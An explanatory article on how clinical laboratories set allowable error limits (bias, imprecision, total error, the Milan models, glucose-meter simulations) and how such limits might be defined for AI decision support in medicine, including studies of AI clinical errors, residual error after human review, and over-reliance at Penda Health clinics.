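# Setting allowable error limits for AI in high-stakes professional work

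## What an error specification is and how laboratories came to use them

An error specification, or error limit, is the amount of error considered acceptable for a stated purpose, expressed as a number and set before a method goes into use. Clinical laboratories, which measure substances in patients' blood and other samples, have debated these limits since the 1960s and have settled on a few ways of deriving them. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise doctors and lawyers and do some of their work. These systems also make mistakes, and anyone who uses one has accepted some rate of error, whether or not they wrote it down. Laboratories are worth studying because they recorded their limits and tried to justify them.

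Glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c) is the share of a patient's haemoglobin that has sugar attached to it. Doctors use it to judge how well a person with diabetes has controlled their blood sugar over the past few months. In *Strategies to define performance specifications in laboratory medicine*, Panteghini, Ceriotti and colleagues use two thresholds from a large diabetes trial, with control being good below 53 mmol/mol and poor above 64. A patient at 58.5 is halfway between them. If the measurement can be wrong by more than 5.5 in either direction, the laboratory might report this patient as well controlled one month and poorly controlled the next, though nothing about the patient has changed. They therefore set the limit at ±5.5 mmol/mol, or 9.4% of the value.

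That reasoning works for the patient in the middle, but a patient whose true value is 54 crosses the lower line with an error of barely more than 1. Every real method has some error, so some patients near a line will get results on the wrong side of it, and no limit above zero prevents that. Somebody has to decide how much of this to accept. Panteghini and colleagues say the essential question of the field is how much medical harm from measurement error it is acceptable to leave undetected.

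A laboratory has to decide early how much error to allow, because a wrong result looks exactly like a right one on the doctor's screen. Once it has bought an analyser and measured its errors, it may also be tempted to find them acceptable. *Determining Allowable Total Error Goals and Limits* (Campbell and Astles, 2025), a standard that the US Food and Drug Administration recognises, tells laboratories and manufacturers to fix their acceptance criteria before they study a method's performance.

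### Bias, imprecision and total error

When a laboratory measures the same sample many times, the results differ from the correct value in two ways. Their average may be too high or too low, and the size of that difference is the bias, or systematic error. The individual results also scatter around their average. This scatter is the imprecision, or random error, which laboratories express as a standard deviation or as a percentage of the mean.

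The distinction matters because repeating a test reduces the effect of scatter but not bias. Panteghini and colleagues describe a simulation with HDL cholesterol, which doctors use in calculating the ten-year risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. In blood with very high triglycerides, two commercial methods measured HDL about 20% too low, and a repeat test by the same method would most likely have given a similar error. For men whose true risk was 4%, this bias raised the calculated risk above 5% in roughly two thirds of cases, and at that level a doctor may wrongly move from advice about diet and exercise to drugs.

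A doctor who gets one number gets both kinds of error at once, and total error is the sum that accounts for this:

**total error = |bias| + 1.65 × standard deviation**

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the bias counts, not its direction. The 1.65 comes from the bell curve. If results are normally distributed, 5% of them lie more than 1.65 standard deviations above their average. Bias shifts the whole curve to one side, so nearly all the large errors fall on that side and it is enough to count one tail, which is what "one-sided 95%" means.

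Take a method with a bias of 2% and an imprecision of 2%. Its total error is 2 + 1.65 × 2 = 5.3%. About 95 results in 100 will be within 5.3% of the true value, and the other five will nearly all be wrong in the direction of the bias. (With no bias at all, large errors would turn up on both sides, and about one result in ten would lie beyond 1.65 standard deviations. For that case the two-sided multiplier, roughly 2, is the right one.)

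The formula measures how large the error is, but the allowable total error has to be set separately. This limit is the largest combined systematic and random error that a single result may carry. James Westgard, the American clinical chemist who introduced total error, has insisted on this distinction for decades, most recently in *Perspectives on Analytical Quality Management* (Westgard, 2022), after critics blamed the formula for how other people had set their limits.

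The size of the margin is also a choice. Westgard and Westgard recount in *Total Analytic Error* that the original rule required the bias plus 2 standard deviations to fit within the allowable error. Later versions required 4, 5 or 6 standard deviations, because a method with more margin is easier to keep under control from day to day.

Combining bias and imprecision into one figure also loses information. Suppose three methods each have a total error of 5.3%, and a patient's true HbA1c is 51, below the cutoff of 53. A method with 2% bias and 2% imprecision will put this patient over the cutoff about one time in six if the bias is upward. A method with no bias and 3.2% imprecision will do so about one time in nine, and a method that always reads 5.3% high, with no scatter, will do so every time. Oosterhuis, Bayat and colleagues make this objection in general terms in *The use of error and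 uncertainty methods in the medical laboratory*. They argue that bias and imprecision have quite different effects on who gets misclassified, and that the combined figure hides which one is responsible. They also note that HbA1c has separate goals of 2% for bias and 3% for imprecision, alongside a practical limit of 6% for total error. A laboratory that only just met both separate goals would have a total error of 6.95% by the formula, which is over the 6% limit.

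### From a rule of thumb to three models

In 1963 D. B. Tonks, who had studied 170 Canadian laboratories, proposed as a rule of thumb that a test's imprecision should stay below a quarter of its reference range, the span of values usual in healthy people. The rule is easy to apply but does not take into account what a doctor will do with the result. *Analytical performance specifications in clinical chemistry* raises the fair question of why the discussion continues more than 50 years after Tonks.

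Westgard and two colleagues published the total error concept in 1974. Until then, laboratories had judged bias and imprecision separately, a practice they took from conventional analytical chemistry. Chemists there usually measured a sample several times and averaged the results, which reduced imprecision and left bias as the main concern. Westgard and Westgard point out that a clinical laboratory typically measures each patient's specimen only once, so imprecision directly affects the reported result.

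The idea met resistance at a 1976 conference in Aspen, where some 30 leading pathologists and clinical chemists agreed to limit imprecision to a fixed fraction of natural biological variation but set no limit for bias. Many of them assumed that a laboratory could deal with bias by defining its own normal range. Westgard had argued that laboratories often ran two or more methods for the same substance and could not ignore the differences between them. He recalls that one of the deans of pathology took "strong objection to the idea that you place so much emphasis on accuracy", and that this settled the matter.

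Later evidence shows that Westgard was right about this. In *Setting analytical performance specifications based on outcome studies*, Horvath, Bossuyt and colleagues cite a study of dialysis patients in which the number who met the treatment targets for parathyroid hormone differed by 16% depending on which commercial test the laboratory used. Bringing the tests into line with one another would have changed treatment for about a fifth of patients. A treatment guideline gives one target for everybody, so a laboratory's own normal range doesn't help a doctor who follows the guideline.

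Laboratories eventually adopted error specifications because of proficiency testing, in which an outside organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and grades their answers. The programmes generally allowed one measurement per sample, so each answer included both bias and scatter, and the organisers needed a single limit for the combined error. They published tables of these limits, but it was often unclear where the figures came from.

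In 1999 more than 100 specialists from 27 countries met in Stockholm to agree on where they should come from. The draft that Westgard (1999) posted online as the *1999 Stockholm Consensus Statement* has five levels, best first:

1. the effect of measurement error on patients' outcomes in a specific clinical setting;
2. its effect on clinical decisions in general, judged from biological variation or from clinicians' opinions;
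3. published recommendations from professional bodies or experts;
4. goals set by regulators or by the organisers of proficiency testing;
5. the current state of the art.

Users were to choose the highest available level that suited their purpose. Horvath and colleagues found that over the next 15 years, researchers published very few papers on outcome-based criteria, which made up the top level.

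A second conference, in Milan in November 2014, reduced the five levels to three models, which Sandberg, Fraser and colleagues (2015) describe in *Defining analytical performance specifications*. An outcome-based limit is based on how errors affect decisions and, through them, patients. A variation-based limit keeps measurement error small relative to the natural fluctuation of the substance in the body. A state-of-the-art limit is based on what the best laboratories, or a stated percentage of all laboratories, achieve. The list no longer includes the recommendations of experts and regulators as a separate source. This seems right, because such recommendations always rest, directly or indirectly, on one or more of the three models, as Jones, Bell and colleagues (2024) observe in *Applying the Milan models to setting analytical performance specifications*.

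Sources disagree on whether the three models form a ranking. Sandberg and colleagues call them a simplified hierarchy and prefer outcomes and biological variation to the state of the art. Panteghini and colleagues, several of whom had signed the consensus, wrote about three years later that the models rest on different principles and need not be a hierarchy. Bossuyt (2026), in *Frameworks of health outcomes for performance specifications in laboratory medicine*, says that they are not a hierarchy and that people can use them as alternatives depending on circumstances. The distinction matters because a laboratory that falls back on the state of the art should explain why if the models are ranked, but can simply pick the model its equipment already satisfies if they are alternatives. The Milan text includes the safeguard that anyone who proposes a limit should state the rationale, the source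 and the quality of the evidence behind it.

Laboratories still use the three models as their framework, and Campbell and Astles base their 2025 standard on them. In *Model 1b analytical performance specifications* (2026), Horvath, Sandberg and colleagues list the uses of the resulting limits, including checking devices before they go on sale, grading laboratories, monitoring new reagent batches and guiding purchases. They also report that specialists still disagree about which model suits which test.

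### What a complete specification states

Jones and colleagues quote the Milan definition of performance specifications as "criteria that specify (in numerical terms) the quality required for analytical performance". The definition ties that quality to clinical needs and better health, so a number alone does not meet it. Jones and colleagues call a specification without further explanation unusable, and they want three things stated along with the figure.

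An error limit depends partly on who will apply it and to what. A laboratory that certifies reference materials needs a tighter limit than a hospital laboratory doing routine work. The limit also depends on the test's purpose. A quick, rough test for the hormone cortisol improves results when doctors use it to check that they are drawing blood from the right vein near the adrenal gland, but it is not nearly good enough for diagnosing a patient with too much cortisol.

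The specification must also name the property it limits, because a limit of five per cent means something different for each property. A limit on bias applies to the average of several measurements, a limit on imprecision applies to their spread, and a limit on total error applies to each single result.

Limits also differ in their aim, which is probably the difference readers overlook most often. A regulator's limit is typically wide, so that only severely underperforming laboratories fail. A maintenance limit is meant to catch any decline from performance that is already acceptable. An improvement limit is tighter, and flags either the poorest performers or everyone who falls short of the best. An aspirational limit gives manufacturers a target that may be beyond any existing method. Passing a regulatory limit therefore shows that a laboratory is not among the worst, but not that its results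 are good enough for the patients who depend on them.

### From measurements to judgements

AI decision support is software that takes in the material of a case, such as a scan, a patient's record or a stack of contracts, and gives an assessment or recommendation to a professional, who makes the decision. Other systems act without a professional's decision, and so replace the professional for that task. Both kinds of system often produce a category rather than a quantity, such as whether a scan needs a specialist's attention or whether a contract contains an unusual clause. A wrong category has no size in per cent, so people count these errors instead of measuring them.

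A false negative is a problem case that the system passes, and a false positive is a clear case that it flags. Sensitivity is the share of problem cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of clear cases that it passes.

Laboratories know these errors well, because a measurement error can turn into one when a doctor compares the result with a cut-off. For fasting glucose, Panteghini and colleagues report a limit of ±6.15%, worked out in the same way as the one for HbA1c, for a patient in the middle of the range between healthy and diabetic. They also report a simulation of errors of exactly that size. When every reading was 6.15% too high, 18.1% of healthy people were classified as having impaired fasting glucose, the stage before diabetes (false positives). When every reading was 6.15% too low, 12.6% of people with impaired fasting glucose were classified as healthy (false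 negatives). Measurement errors within the allowable limit can therefore still cause many wrong classifications.

Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans, of which 50 show a disease, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It finds 45 of the 50 and misses 5. Of the 950 clear scans, it passes 855 and flags 95. The system is 90% accurate, but its 100 errors consist of 5 missed diseases and 95 false alarms, and few people would think a missed disease and a false alarm equally bad. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors are of each kind, much as total error doesn't show how much comes from bias and how much from scatter. It also leaves out everything that Jones and colleagues ask for, namely the setting, the kind of error being limited, and whether 90% is a bare minimum or an ambition.

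Somebody has to choose an error limit for every system that goes into use. Laboratories can base theirs on how errors affect patients, on the natural biological variation in what they measure, or on what the best laboratories achieve. Can anyone derive a limit for an AI system in the same way?

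## What counts as an error when AI advises a professional

An AI system may name the wrong disease, omit a test the patient needed that day, or mention a symptom that appears nowhere in the record. Limiting such errors requires counting them, and choices about how to count can make the same system look several times better or worse.

### The unit

An AI system that judges 99% of contract clauses correctly can still make errors in most contracts. If each contract has 200 clauses and the errors are independent, the system will misjudge at least one clause in about 87% of contracts.

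Hospital care raises the same problem, because a patient passes through a series of decisions before the final diagnosis. Most tests of medical AI score only that diagnosis. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also scored the decisions along the way. They used 96 admissions to a Chinese cardiology department, 96 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of US hospital records, and 108 teaching cases from ASCENT, a public benchmark. They replayed each case in stages. At each stage, the AI system saw only the evidence that clinicians could have had by then, and it had to recommend tests, treatments and whether to send the patient home. Three clinicians then rated each run in a sample of 300 complete runs, and senior physicians settled large disagreements.

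On the Chinese cases, 55.2% of the runs that reached an acceptable diagnosis included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The share was 76.2% on the US records and 39.6% on the teaching cases. The US and teaching-case figures come from four systems built on fairly small open models, so they are probably a poor guide to the best current ones. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the same problem when Chen and colleagues ran it on the Chinese cases. It reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs, and 35.2% of those included a potentially unsafe decision. Its error rate was therefore about 8% of runs if only a wrong final diagnosis counts as an error, and about 41% if an unsafe step also counts.

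A third possible figure is the rate per decision. Across all the systems on the Chinese cases, 23% of decisions at admission were potentially unsafe, rising to 29% for the last decision before discharge. Nobody used any of these decisions to treat a patient, so all the rates describe harm that clinicians could foresee rather than harm that happened.

Whether to count errors per decision or per case depends on how people will use the system. If a doctor checks every recommendation before acting, the hospital can use the error rate per decision to estimate how many errors the doctor will need to catch. If the system manages a case without such checks, an error in any of its decisions can affect the patient, so the limit should apply to the whole case.

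### The answer treated as correct

Counting errors requires someone to supply the right answers, which together form the reference standard. A laboratory can often buy a reference material with a certified value. For a diagnosis or a legal judgement, the reference is usually the opinion of experts, who do not always agree.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The diagnosis requires that at least 10% of the cells in a bone marrow sample are plasma cells of a particular kind. Plasma cells range in appearance from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced specialists disagree about the borderline ones, sometimes enough to change the diagnosis. Developers commonly label an AI system's training data by majority vote among specialists, so a disputed cell gets a definite label and the data show no sign of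 the dispute. A system that scores 94% against such labels agrees with the panel's majority 94% of the time, which is a weaker claim than being right 94% of the time.

The disagreement is even larger when experts judge harm. Chen and colleagues asked ten people with clinical backgrounds to rate the same 50 AI errors. Their agreement on whether an error carried moderate or severe potential harm was 0.16 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because clinicians could not read all the decisions, the researchers also had another AI model rate them. That model classified 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe and the clinicians classified 23.5%, so a hospital that relied on the model alone would have reported about twice the error rate.

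An unreliable reference also restricts how tight a limit can usefully be. If the reference is wrong in 5% of cases, a perfect system will appear to err in 5% of cases, and no one can use that reference to check a limit of 1%. A specification for an AI system should therefore name who supplied the answers and how often they agreed. (The amount of disagreement among experts might itself be a basis for a limit, which is a separate matter.)

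### Kinds of error and their severity

Chen and colleagues rated each decision for both clinical acceptability and potential harm. These ratings can diverge, since an unnecessary test can be unacceptable but do the patient no real damage, and a defensible treatment can still carry a moderate risk. Among runs on Chinese cases with an acceptable diagnosis, 24.8% included an unacceptable decision, and more than twice that share included a potentially harmful one.

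The most frequent failure in those cases was omitting an urgent action, which made up 42.0%, compared with 15.0% for premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early). Reviewers can easily overlook omissions because the text may be entirely correct, and they have to think of what should have been there.

A review of a system in use in Kenya illustrates how much the definition of an error matters. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 patient records from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinicians there could request comments on a case from a large language model, an AI system trained on text. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases. In 3.4%, it contained invented or inaccurate material. In one note, for example, the model expanded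 "FGC", the clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision". In 7.8%, the physicians found a recommendation that could actively harm the patient, such as an unsuitable drug. They considered about a third of these recommendations major and the rest minor.

Someone could therefore defend an error rate of 1%, 2.5%, 3.4% or 7.8% for this tool. A single limit on "errors" would let the supplier pick the lowest figure. Separate limits for major and minor errors would help, but someone would still have to decide how many minor errors are as bad as one major error.

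### Bias and imprecision in an AI system

An AI system shows the equivalent of laboratory bias when it makes the same error on every similar case. It is imprecise when it gives different answers to the same question or to a rewording of it. The Nairobi model's misreading of "FGC" was bias if it happened every time the abbreviation appeared, and imprecision if it happened only occasionally.

Two systems with the same accuracy can differ in whether their errors repeat. If both are right 95% of the time, one might always fail on the same 5% of cases, while the other has a 5% chance of failing on any case each time it is asked. Asking three times and taking the majority answer lowers the second system's error rate to about 0.7% but leaves the first system's at 5%.

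Bias is also worse in an AI system than in an individual doctor, because every user shares it. A doctor who cannot recognise an unusual form of a disease will miss it in their own patients, and a colleague may well notice. When a hundred hospitals use one model, its blind spot affects patients in all of them, and a second opinion from the same model won't help. An average score can hide the problem. Gitau describes how a system could do well on typical plasma cells but fail on the variants found mostly in aggressive disease. Because those variants are rare, the failures would have little effect on its overall score.

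*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured imprecision in 18 leading models using 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

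The same five models got every family right at least once in four attempts, so their failures on these questions were scatter from one try to the next. Asking repeatedly can reduce scatter, but that doesn't help a user who asks once and acts on the answer.

Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong in four tries, and on which a failure would look absurd, so these scores don't estimate error in professional work. The gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone, but an organisation that asked a system each question only once would not see it.

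The formula for total error adds two distances, so it does not apply to wrong categories. A tester can get the same information by running each case several times, with some changes in wording, and reporting how often the system is wrong and what share of cases it gets wrong every time.

### Errors before and after the analysis

Laboratory staff have long known that a test result can be useless even when the analyser works perfectly. The nurse may draw blood from a patient who should have fasted but didn't (a pre-analytical error), or the doctor may misread the report (a post-analytical error). Both kinds of error have counterparts in AI.

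Carobene, Cadamuro and colleagues give an example in *EFLM checklist for the assessment of AI/ML studies in laboratory medicine*. Laboratories report D-dimer, which doctors measure when they suspect a blood clot, in either of two units, and the numbers differ by a factor of about two. If a hospital gives a model the number without the unit, the model may treat a normal result as a high one. Such mistakes are hard to find even when experts check the data.

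Patients can also supply misleading input. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* compares six models on 1,273 medical exam cases. Turning the written case into a conversation with a simulated patient changed accuracy by no more than 6 percentage points. When the simulated patient's account reflected cognitive biases, accuracy fell markedly in all six models. A model that stays within an error limit on tidy written cases may therefore exceed it when people describe their own symptoms.

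A post-analytical error happens when the AI's output is right but the patient gets no benefit from it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an infant who came to a Penda clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and who died. The AI tool had generated several urgent alerts recommending oxygen and a recheck of the child's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when alerts did not appear reliably on clinicians' screens, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. A count of wrong AI outputs would not include this case.

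Somebody has to decide whether a limit covers such failures. For laboratories, *Diagnostic quality model (DQM)* (Lennerz, Salgado and colleagues, 2023) treats diagnostic quality as the sum of three layers: the test itself, the procedures around it, and the service that delivers the result to doctors and patients. The effect of an AI tool is then the quality with the tool minus the quality without it. This approach seems right for advice in general, and it requires measuring the professional and the AI together.

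### Residual error

When a professional reviews the AI's output, two things can happen to the error rate. The reviewer catches some of the AI's errors, and also changes some correct outputs into wrong ones. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI errs, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *i* the share of correct outputs that review turns into errors. The error that remains after review, the residual error, is then:

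**residual error = e(1 − c) + i(1 − e)**

If an AI has an error rate (*e*) of 5%, it gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of those errors (*c*) catches 300 and misses 200. If the reviewer also changes 1% of the 9,500 correct outputs to wrong answers (*i*), that adds 95 errors, for a total of 295, or 2.95% of cases.

Review has lowered the error rate from 5% to 2.95%, but this benefit depends on the AI's own error rate. If the AI errs in only 1% of cases and the reviewer is unchanged, the reviewer misses an error in 0.4% of cases and introduces one in 0.99%. The total of 1.39% is worse than the AI alone. Review lowers the error rate only while *ec*, the share of cases in which the reviewer corrects an error, is larger than *i*(1 − *e*), the share in which the reviewer introduces one. Having a human check everything is therefore not a safeguard in itself, and it becomes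 a weaker one as systems improve, unless reviewers also become more careful about overruling them.

"Catches" has to mean that the right output replaces the wrong one, because an objection alone often doesn't fix the error. Chen and colleagues stopped AI systems at their first error and let them continue after different kinds of feedback. The systems fixed 24.8% of the errors when told only that the decision was not accepted, and 73.6% when told the problem, the right action and the reason. But within the next two stages, a new and unrelated unsafe problem followed 30.2% of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. If a system keeps working on a case after review, the formula therefore needs to be checked at the end of the case as well as at the step where the reviewer intervened.

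The formula treats all errors as equally severe and equally easy to notice. Reviewers probably find obvious errors more often than plausible ones. If the AI and the professional share a blind spot, *c* may be close to zero for the errors the AI makes there.

### How often professionals catch AI errors

Most recent measurements suggest *c* = 60% is optimistic. The realistic value depends largely on over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice. The opposite failure, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice.

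In the Kenyan records that Agweyu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians did not act on 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations, which makes *c* about 42%. They adopted 25 in full and 42 in part, so harmful AI advice appeared in the final notes of 4.6% of all cases. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. With *c* at 42% in the worked example above, the residual error would be 3.85%.

Physicians did better in a more recent experiment. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with a language model. When physicians had the right answer and the model gave a wrong one, they kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. They resisted 92% of wrong answers without a supporting citation, but only 35% of those with one. Citations also made them more willing to adopt correct advice (77% with a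 citation, 34% without), so it isn't obvious that removing citations would help.

Experience partly protects professionals from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the size of the drop may differ in a real clinic. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports a smaller loss in a professional dermatology task, where misleading advice lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 43.9%.

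There is much less evidence on *i*, although it matters just as much. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. If every override of correct advice led to a wrong decision, participants introduced about twice as many errors as they removed. The interface design changed how much people trusted the AI, but it did not help them tell good advice from bad. Participants followed 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice with one design, compared with 77.4% and 35.4% with another.

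### Measuring the whole arrangement at Penda Health

Laboratory experiments can estimate *c* and *i*, but an organisation can also measure the final error rate directly, with and without AI. Korom and colleagues did this at 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. By then Penda had rebuilt its tool to run in the background of every visit and check the clinician's work, while leaving all decisions to the clinician. A green light meant no concern, yellow offered advice that the clinician could open or ignore, and red required the clinician to read a warning before going on.

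Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool, and the study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Korom and colleagues give the results as relative reductions and as the number of visits needed to avoid one error. Together these imply roughly the following error rates for the main study period:

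| Part of the visit | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% |

The formula for residual error applies here with the roles reversed. The clinician errs first, the AI reviews, and *c* depends on both whether the tool raises an alert and whether the clinician acts on it. Whether clinicians acted on alerts made a large difference. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, which could have been chance. Penda then kept the same language model but made the tool faster, coached its clinicians, and told them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the 12.7% reduction in treatment errors followed.

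The results call for caution, partly because OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Raters also often disagreed about what was an error, with kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement of this kind tends to shrink a difference between groups rather than create one, so the improvement is more believable than the error rates themselves. Clinicians noticed imprecision too, and one complained that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management".

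Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network, which enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool but was still compatible with no effect. The clinicians who had the tool again wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans.

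Experts in the trial also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They judged the clinicians' decision to follow or ignore the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. By that measure, the clinicians' decisions were a bigger problem than the AI's advice, and an error limit on the AI's output would not address them.

In the first study, physicians found an error in about half of the treatment plans. In the second, about 2% of patients had a treatment failure within two weeks. The studies covered different visits and used different definitions, but the wide gap suggests that most of the errors physicians counted caused no detectable harm within two weeks. To base a limit on harm to patients, one would need to know how many of these errors lead to one treatment failure.

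## Limits derived from patient outcomes in laboratory testing

Two kinds of study can connect measurement error with harm to patients, and the Milan consensus accepts either as the basis for an outcome-based limit. In a direct study, researchers test some patients with a better method and others with a worse one, treat everyone by the same rules, and compare their outcomes. In an indirect study, researchers estimate, usually by simulation, how many decisions a given amount of error would change, and infer the harm from that.

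In 2015, Horvath and colleagues outlined a direct study of testing for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Hospitals would randomly assign patients with a suspected heart attack to an older troponin test or a newer, more sensitive one. Doctors would respond to positive and negative results in the same way in both groups, and researchers would compare deaths, readmissions or quality of life after 90 days. *Outcome-based analytical performance specifications* (Horvath, Bell and colleagues, 2024) still described such trials as unavailable.

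The main obstacle to deriving limits from patient outcomes is the number of patients a trial would need. A test affects patients only through the decisions that follow it, and most patients get the same treatment whichever method the laboratory uses. Suppose 10% of patients have a bad outcome, and a better method changes the treatment of 2% of them, preventing one bad outcome for every ten changes. The rate falls from 10% to 9.8%, and a trial would need roughly 350,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Manufacturers may also replace the method before such a trial ends. Once a trial has shown that a test is worth doing, a second trial to find out how precise it must be seems less urgent.

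Direct evidence is still useful because it can contradict expectations. Patients on the blood thinner warfarin need regular measurements of how quickly their blood clots. In the randomised trials that Horvath and colleagues cite from their 2015 review, patients who tested themselves with portable devices and adjusted their own doses had fewer clots and fewer deaths, with no more bleeding. This was unexpected because portable devices are less accurate than laboratories and were assumed to lead to wrong doses. The patients probably did better because they tested more often. Counting only wrong doses per reading would have favoured the laboratory.

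### Simulating a home glucose meter

Home glucose meters suit the indirect approach because a person with diabetes chooses an insulin dose directly from the reading. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), and too little leaves blood sugar high, which damages the body over years.

Smith, Shinkins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a framework for outcome-based analytical performance specifications*, reviewed 82 indirect studies and found the same three steps in all of them. The researchers start with true values, add error to get measured values, and then count the consequences of the difference. Smith and colleagues largely credit the usual way of adding error to a paper by James Boyd and David Bruns, *Quality specifications for glucose meters* (2001). A typical version is:

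**measured value = true value + (true value × random number × imprecision) + bias**

The random number comes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it is usually small and as often negative as positive.

*User Performance Evaluation of Four Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems* uses an insulin dosing rule from a diabetes teaching centre in San Francisco. The patient takes one unit for every 15 g of carbohydrate in the meal, plus one unit for every 25 mg/dL of blood glucose above a target of 100 mg/dL. For a meal containing 60 g of carbohydrate and a true glucose of 200 mg/dL, the right dose is 4 + 4 = 8 units.

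If this patient uses a meter with an imprecision of 5% that also reads 5% too high, the bias is 10 mg/dL at this level. If the random number is 1.2, the meter shows 200 + (200 × 1.2 × 0.05) + 10 = 222 mg/dL. The rule gives 8.88 units, which the patient rounds to 9, one unit too many.

A computer repeats this thousands of times, with many true values, for each combination of bias and imprecision. For a single true value, the bell curve gives the answer without a simulation. At a true glucose of 200, with doses rounded to whole units, the shares of wrong doses are:

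| Bias | Imprecision | Wrong by 1 unit or more | Wrong by 2 units or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 21% | 0.02% |
| +5% | 5% | 41% | 0.3% |
| none | 10% | 53% | 6% |

The last step is to find the error level at which wrong doses become unacceptable, which requires deciding how large a dose error to tolerate and how often. The limit changes with that decision, even when the meter, the patient and the dosing rule stay the same. If errors of two units or more are tolerable in 5% of doses, a meter without bias may have an imprecision of up to 9.6%. If they are tolerable in only 1% of doses, the limit is 7.3%. If errors of even one unit matter and are tolerable in 5% of doses, the limit is 3.2%.

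Boyd and Bruns ran the full simulation with several dosing rules and glucose ranges. About 8% to 23% of doses differed from the intended one when total error was 5%, and 16% to 45% did when it was 10%. Errors of two or more steps on the dosing scale occurred more than 5% of the time once bias or imprecision exceeded 10% to 15%. For patients to get the intended dose 95% of the time, both bias and imprecision had to be below 1% or 2%.

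Boyd later took part in a similar study of intensive care, where nurses adjust insulin frequently to keep glucose in a narrow range. Karon, Boyd and Klee (2010), in *Glucose Meter Performance Criteria for Tight Glycemic Control Estimated by Simulation Modeling*, used 29,920 glucose values from real patients to simulate meters with total errors of 10%, 15% and 20%. Doses wrong by one category were common at all three levels, but doses wrong by three or more categories, the ones most likely to cause hypoglycaemia, were infrequent except at 20%. They concluded that meters within 15% were unlikely to produce such large errors. This limit is far looser than the 1% or 2% from 2001, partly because it is meant to prevent only the doses most likely to hurt someone.

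Campos-Náñez, Fortwaengler and Breton (2017), in *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy*, followed simulated patients to see what wrong doses did to them, which neither of the studies above did. They used a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to model 100 adults with type 1 diabetes. Each virtual patient spent 30 days with each of 43 commercial meters and with one perfect meter. Meals and habits were the same every time, so only the meter could change the results.

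With the perfect meter, HbA1c averaged 8.8% (about 73 mmol/mol), and each patient had an estimated 1.4 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia in six months. Severe means that the person needs somebody's help. One meter read 23.6 mg/dL too high on average. Its users took more insulin, so their HbA1c fell to 8.4%, but severe episodes rose to 2.3. Another read 21.9 mg/dL too low, and its users had an HbA1c of 9.2% and only 1.0 severe episodes. Bias in a glucose meter therefore exchanges one harm for another, and anyone who derives a limit from these results has to decide how many emergencies are as bad as a given rise in long-term blood sugar. Scatter had little effect on HbA1c but did increase severe episodes. (One of the three authors worked for Roche Diabetes Care, which sells meters.)

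Most of the 82 simulation studies count misclassified patients but do not model the effects on their health. The few that do all concern glucose control. Another weakness is that the "true" values in the simulations usually come from real instruments, which have errors of their own. Only a handful of studies tried to remove that error before running the simulation.

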